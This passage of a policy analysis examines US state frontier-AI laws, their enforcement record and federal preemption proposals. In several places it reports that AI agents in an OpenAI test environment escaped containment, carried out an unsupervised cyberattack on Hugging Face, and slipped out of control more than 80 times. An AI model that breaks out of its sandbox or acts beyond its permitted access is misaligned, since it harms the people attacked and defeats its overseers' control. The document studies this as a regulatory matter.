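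New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word. Their shorter, 72-hour deadline would not have produced a report on the Hugging Face hack, because the hack doesn't meet the definition. SB 53 requires an annual review of which models and companies it should cover, but not of what counts as an incident. New York's office has more room to respond because it can consider additional reporting requirements, though a company could argue that the office may not rewrite the definition.

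The states still acted quickly. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement on July 21, fifteen attorneys general demanded an explanation (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Their letter criticized OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was really isolated. By the end of September, California had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16, less than four months after the announcement. By comparison, several states had been investigating Character.AI for a year or two before much became public.

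Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a law on public nuisances, meaning conditions that harm the public at large. Its heading does not cite SB 53, but the state could still use the unfair competition claim to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53. In the introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards, two acts that closely resemble ones SB 53 prohibits.

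Bonta had a practical reason to prefer the older laws, because SB 53 provides only for a fine and he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from its risky practices. A public nuisance claim lets a court order a company to end a danger before anyone is hurt, but it is harder to win. The state must show that OpenAI's testing threatens the public, and OpenAI can point to the changes it has made since July. Its spokesman told Boone that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

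### What the public cannot see

SB 53 exempts three kinds of documents from California's public records law: incident reports, assessments of the risks from internal use of models, and reports from employees. The state may share incident and employee reports with legislators, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions for incident reports and internal risk assessments.

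Developers can also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. In Illinois, a developer publishes a redacted audit report and sends the same version to the attorney general. The state can ask for access to the report, but the law lets the developer redact that copy too, so the attorney general would probably need other investigative powers to read the rest.

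Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and companies may report more if they do not expect their reports to be published immediately. But the hack also shows how secrecy can leave the public uninformed. Bonta's complaint says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned that number only because of the lawsuit, which was brought under an older law. The complaint also says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

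From January 2027, the emergency office must publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. If the totals are close to zero, readers won't know whether developers had few incidents, failed to report them, or correctly decided that most didn't have to be reported.

### Supporters and critics

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states while the country lacks a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have followed it. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. That similarity is good evidence against the claim that every state will write conflicting rules, at least for frontier models. Supporters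 can also argue that the laws were meant to reveal what developers do, and the Midas Project could not have made its September complaint without the framework that OpenAI published.

Critics who want stronger laws include Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. After the hack, Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The bill defined safety incidents to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this clearly raised the risk of a disaster. That might have covered the hack, so Wiener has a point about reporting. It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI believed it had isolated its test environment and might have told an auditor so.

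Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. The new rules don't cover an engineer who discovers a danger but has no responsibility for safety. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a suspected violation. The gap affects employees without safety responsibilities who report a danger that may not be illegal.

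In August, OpenAI asked California legislators to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request broke with the usual assumption that companies want less regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), and OpenAI had opposed the original law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have learned from the hack. It may also have expected stricter rules anyway and preferred to help write them, or seen that smaller competitors would find them harder to meet. None of these motives would make the proposed amendments wrong.

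Other critics want no state laws on frontier models at all. The main objection to SB 1047 in 2024, that it dealt with hypothetical disasters while ignoring existing harms, has become much weaker because AI agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack in July 2026. A better objection is that the laws add little. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that major developers already published frameworks, and a $1 million fine will not stop a company from releasing a model it expects to earn billions. Opponents also argue that frontier models are a national matter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes several ways the Trump administration could attack laws like New York's.

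### Six predictions

The predictions below are inferences from the evidence on state AI laws, and their percentages are rough judgments.

1. **The first penalty under any of the three laws will be for a missing, late or misleading document (85 percent).** Three of the four grounds for a penalty in California concern documents, reports or statements. Lawyers in Illinois's biometric cases also concentrated on the breaches that were easiest to prove. The prediction fails if the first penalty is for releasing a dangerous model or leaving out a promised safeguard.

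2. **California will not collect a penalty under SB 53 before 2028 (80 percent).** The state has taken no public action on the Midas Project's complaints, and it used other laws after the hack. New York's Department of Financial Services offers a useful comparison. Its cybersecurity rules for financial companies took effect in March 2017, and it did not bring its first charges under them until July 2020. A single settlement with OpenAI that includes an SB 53 penalty would prove the prediction wrong.

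3. **After the next serious incident, states will again rely mainly on general laws (80 percent).** Bonta did so in November, as did the states that sued OpenAI in June and October. General laws allow court orders that SB 53 does not, and they work in states without a frontier law. An attorney general who sued mainly under a frontier statute would disprove this.

4. **California's first yearly report will count fewer than ten critical safety incidents (75 percent).** The state decided that even the Hugging Face hack did not qualify. This is the earliest test, since the first report is due at the start of 2027. A count anywhere near the 80 losses of control at OpenAI would mean that developers are reporting much more than the law seems to require.

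5. **Developers will make their frameworks less specific (65 percent).** OpenAI's promise of numbered ratings gave its critics an easy case, and developers responded to California's training data law with summaries that contained little. Anyone can test this by comparing the versions published in 2026 and 2028. It fails if OpenAI keeps its ratings and starts publishing them, or if New York's office writes rules that force companies to be precise.

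6. **The first Illinois audits will nearly all find substantial compliance (75 percent).** The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor judges the company largely against a framework it wrote itself. In New York City, employers with poor bias audits could simply decline to publish them, but Illinois developers won't have that option. If two or more of the first audits find that a company did not substantially comply, the audits will be a stronger check than this prediction assumes.

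## What does the record mean for federal preemption?

Since 2025 the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws, few of which have led to a penalty. Preemption generally requires an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has given that power. By December 2026 neither existed for AI. The main proposals had also narrowed from a ban on enforcing almost any civil AI law to a ban on three kinds of rules for AI developers.

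### The ten-year moratorium

The House put the broadest proposal into its 2025 budget bill, which it passed by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The clause would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text reprinted in Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). States could still have passed such laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, doubted that they would, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025). The clause would not have repealed any state law, but it would have made most civil AI laws symbolic for a decade.

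The clause spared any provision that carries a criminal penalty, so prosecutors could have kept charging people over sexual deepfakes, which account for most known punishments under AI-specific laws. Texas could have kept its election deepfake crime, but Arizona would have lost its fine of $10 a day. By Cantwell's reading, victims of sexual deepfakes would have lost their right to sue under state laws written for AI images.

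The effect on general laws was much less clear. The text exempted generally applicable rules that treat AI like comparable technology, but only if they also met two other conditions. One was that the law's main purpose and effect had to be to clear the way for AI, which a consumer protection act fails. A state could have replied that such an act does not regulate AI. OpenAI would probably have answered that a lawsuit over how ChatGPT talks to teenagers does regulate AI, and the courts might have taken years to settle the question.

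Senate Republicans made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Two of them, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

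The margin overstates senators' opposition to the ban. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill* reports that Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted with the majority. Blackburn objected partly to the timing, arguing that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's safety and privacy.

The moratorium also had a constitutional weakness. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting, because Congress may regulate private parties but may not give orders to state legislatures. The moratorium contained no federal rules for AI companies, so states could have raised a similar objection. The best counterargument was that it gave companies a federal right to operate free of state AI rules, much as Congress did for airlines in 1978. A bill that puts federal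 duties on developers largely avoids this objection.

### What an executive order can do

Five months after the Senate vote, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He could only tell federal officials to use powers they already had. In *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen advises companies that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts.

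| Instruction | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department to form a task force and sue states | January 2026 | Joined xAI's case against Colorado, no ruling on the merits |
| Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Not known |
| Commerce Department to deny leftover broadband money to those states | Notice by March 11, 2026 | A policy notice by early September |
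| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its law overrides state laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed statement, July 1 |
| Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard | 90 days after the list | Not known |

The task force needs a legal ground for each lawsuit, and an executive order cannot create one. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects the task force to rely on the Constitution's commerce clause and on existing federal regulations. Neither is promising, because the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on California's pork law weakened the commerce argument and there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with.

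The FTC's policy statement has a similar problem. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the commission proposed that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, the privacy nonprofit, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement describes how an agency interprets its own statute, and courts do not have to follow it. Colorado had replaced the act seven weeks before the commission voted.

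The order protects child safety laws less than ZwillGen suggests. Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding such laws in the bill they were drafting for Congress, but he put no similar limit on the task force or on grant conditions.

Grant conditions are the strongest tool in the order. Trump told agencies to consider requiring states that receive grants to make a binding agreement not to enforce their conflicting AI laws while they receive the money. Like the moratorium, such an agreement would leave a state's law on the books but make it symbolic. However, Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can add a condition only if the statute behind the grant allows it.

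### The bills of 2026

The White House sent Congress its recommendations on March 20, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard." That month Sen. Marsha Blackburn released her own draft. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes her call for "one federal rulebook for AI." In exchange, she offered a duty of care for AI developers, safeguards for minors and an end to Section 230. According to a summary from her office, the draft's section on frontier developers would override only state rules about managing catastrophic risk.

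In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models. Companies would give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, as Lawfare reported in October. A voluntary program imposes no federal duty that a state law could conflict with, so it is a weak basis for preemption. It is also a weak substitute for state laws that require safety reports.

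Two days after the order, representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office wrote that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," which Roll Call found would have the same effect as preemption. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would make the current minimum requirements the maximum.

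Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating with Congress to trade preemption for children's online safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). No text was public. On June 12, as the talks continued, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of states.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan replaced their draft with a narrower bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would make the Commerce Department responsible for frontier safety and let it suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

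Later that month 26 attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists their demands, which include federal safety testing, public findings after incidents and international cooperation to slow the development of dangerous AI. They also asked Congress not to preempt state laws and to give them full authority to enforce federal ones.

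Of the 11 states that had sued OpenAI by the end of November, only Arizona and California had signed. The other nine have Republican attorneys general, who may not have wanted to oppose the president. But their lawsuits also rest on general laws, which both the Obernolte and Trahan proposals would spare.

### Which laws would survive

No court has interpreted any of these proposals, so the entries in the table are readings of their wording.

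| State law | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection law, used against AI companies | Disputed | Survives | Survives |
| Criminal bans on sexual deepfakes | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Civil rules on election deepfakes | Blocked | Survive | Survive |
| California's companion chatbot law | Blocked | Survives | Survives |
| Colorado's 2026 replacement law | Blocked | Mostly survives | Survives |
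| California's rule on training data | Blocked | Blocked | Probably survives |
| Safety frameworks and incident reports for frontier models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* also concludes that the June draft would have left chatbot laws alone, because the draft did not cover generally applicable rules or rules that apply after a model is deployed. The FRONTIER Act forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reports. It expressly preserves general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own AI. California's training data law probably survives because its disclosures have little to do with catastrophic risk.

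Both 2026 proposals would therefore leave almost every civil case that states have brought against AI companies intact. A ban on "any" state rule regulating AI could have threatened most of them. For the cases brought so far, a bill's scope matters far more than whether it lasts three years or ten.

Even the FRONTIER Act could cause disputes over court orders. It bars any state "order" that imposes the forbidden obligations, and its exception covers general laws and orders only if they "do not target" AI developers. In California's suit against OpenAI, for example, the judge could probably still order safer testing. But an order to hire an outside auditor or send incident reports to the state would fall within the areas the bill covers, and OpenAI could argue that the exception doesn't apply because an order naming it targets a developer.

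The word "new" is also a problem, because it could mean obligations that states create after the bill passes, which would leave the three existing frontier laws alone. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at those laws. But a judge might not give a sponsor's summary much weight, so the sponsors should name the laws in the bill or delete "new."

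### How heavy is the burden?

The main argument for preemption is that companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. In the executive order, Trump added that a patchwork of state laws is hardest on start-ups, and that American companies are in a race with foreign adversaries. If few state laws are enforced, the burden may be smaller than supporters of preemption claim.

The best-known estimates of what a patchwork of state laws costs companies concern privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose donors include large technology companies, estimated that 50 state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Its funding is a reason for caution, but official estimates can also be large. In 2019 consultants working for California's Department of Justice estimated the initial cost of complying with the state's consumer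 privacy act at up to $55 billion.

Estimates like these count what companies would spend if they all complied, but many may not. In New York City, only about one in ten employers may have complied with the hiring law. Suppose 2,000 employers each faced a $20,000 bill for audits and paperwork (both invented figures). A standard estimate would be $40 million, but if only one in ten complied, employers would spend $4 million and the public would get a tenth of the audits.

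The claim about small firms has better support. The California consultants estimated that compliance would cost about $50,000 for a business with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. That is $5,000 per employee at a company of ten and $400 at a company of 5,000. Small firms that follow the rules would suffer most, since competitors that ignore them save the money and rarely face a penalty.

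The FRONTIER Act would do almost nothing for small firms, because most duties in the state frontier laws apply only to large developers. The June draft would have helped small developers more, because it overrode California's training data law, which doesn't exempt them. But a company can comply with that law by writing a few paragraphs. AI laws on hiring and lending probably cost small businesses the most, and neither 2026 proposal would override them.

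A threat of federal preemption can reduce compliance with state AI laws even if it never becomes law. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) described companies waiting to learn which state laws the Commerce Department would call onerous. Suppose complying costs $100,000 and there is a 30 percent chance that Congress or a court will remove the law within a year. Waiting saves $30,000 on average. If the fine is $200,000, waiting loses money on average only when the chance of paying the fine that year is above 15 percent. No state AI statute for companies is known to have come close to that rate.

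Winters and Weiland, who wrote for a consumer group that opposes preemption, found that 62 percent of the 219 AI laws they counted in 2025 came from states Trump won in 2024, so the burden does not come mainly from Democratic states. Governors who opposed the moratorium were therefore often defending laws their own party had passed.

The record offers little support for the national security argument for preemption, because no state is publicly known to have used an AI statute to delay a model. A stronger version of the argument is that some dangers need a federal response. A state cannot easily judge whether a model helps a foreign government build a weapon, and three states with separate powers would respond slowly to an emergency. That supports giving the Commerce Department power to suspend a model, but it does not justify preempting New York's reporting rule.

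### How much protection would people lose?

The most common argument against preemption is that Congress has nothing to put in place of state laws. That argument was strong in 2025, when the proposed moratorium included no federal rules for AI companies. But if few of the blocked laws would have led to cases, residents would have lost less than one would expect from the number of laws.

Federal preemption might still have led developers to take down the training data summaries they had published in California without any enforcement. States would also have lost the chance to enforce a law years after passing it, as Texas did with its biometric data law. If a ten-year bar covering that law had started in 2015, Texas could not have sued Meta in 2022.

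The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would replace the state frontier laws with rules that are stronger in several respects. A violation could cost $1 million a day, or $30 million for a month of noncompliance. In California the same lapse might cost $1 million if a court counted it as one violation. The bill also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, which fell outside California's definition. The sponsors finished their text within about a day of OpenAI's announcement, so they almost certainly did not write it in response to the hack.

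State attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' reports and sue under the federal act, though they would have to notify the U.S. Attorney General. If the Justice Department then brought its own case over the same violations, the state's case would pause until the federal one ended. This could frustrate a state if the Justice Department settled for a small sum.

The bill also supports the claim that states are useful places to test policy, since it uses California's threshold for frontier models and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. But from a state law that hasn't been enforced, Congress can mostly learn only how to word a law. No state has tried to prove that a developer ignored its own framework, so none has shown whether a regulator can. If Congress preempted state laws now, federal officials would have to find out without evidence from the states.

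### Bargaining and pressure

An unenforced law can still give a state bargaining power. The only state law that Trump singled out in the December order was Colorado's, which had never been in force. States can also win concessions in exchange for such laws. Without the three frontier statutes, Obernolte and Trahan would have had less reason to let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules they proposed, or to write rules so similar to the state rules they would replace.

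A state also loses little by giving up a law it has never enforced, so a threat to withhold federal money is more likely to work. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) puts the delayed broadband funds at about $20 billion, or roughly $400 million a state. The agency in charge promised guidance over the summer. In early September it told states that more was not coming soon, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). States that might lose money still do not know which of their laws put it at risk.

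California has already faced this kind of choice over its internet regulations, which are not AI laws. Dayen (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that the state could not enforce those regulations for 14 years if it accepted a $1.42 billion broadband grant. The grant works out to about $100 million a year. A letter from the state's utility regulator did not change the conditions, according to Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026). An AI statute that has never produced a penalty would be much easier to trade away for a similar sum.

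Still, federal pressure cannot explain most of the lack of enforcement cases. When Trump signed the order, the Illinois interview law had gone almost six years without a known case, and New York City had barely enforced its hiring law in more than two years. Since then, states have passed new laws on chatbots and frontier AI and filed 11 lawsuits against OpenAI. The clearest effect of the pressure is Colorado's agreement to pause enforcement, though legislators there were already rewriting the law.

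### After the November elections

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. The FRONTIER Act expires with the current Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Trahan has already changed her position on preemption. Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19 she proposed what she calls "floor preemption." The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more. Federal health privacy law treats stricter state privacy rules in much the same way. The change would answer Carson's objection and move the bill much closer to what the 26 attorneys general asked for.

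It is hard to decide which law protects people more. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, but its definition of an incident leaves out a loss of control that hurts nobody. Suppose the federal act covered more kinds of incident but gave companies more time to report them. A judge who compared the laws as a whole might strike down New York's, while one who compared them duty by duty might keep its shorter deadline. Companies would then have to follow both laws, which is the patchwork that supporters of preemption want to end.

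Trump can veto such a bill, and his administration has consistently wanted to limit state laws rather than set a minimum for them. Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. If he and the new Congress cannot agree, state laws will remain in force. New York's RAISE Act will take effect days before the new Congress first meets.
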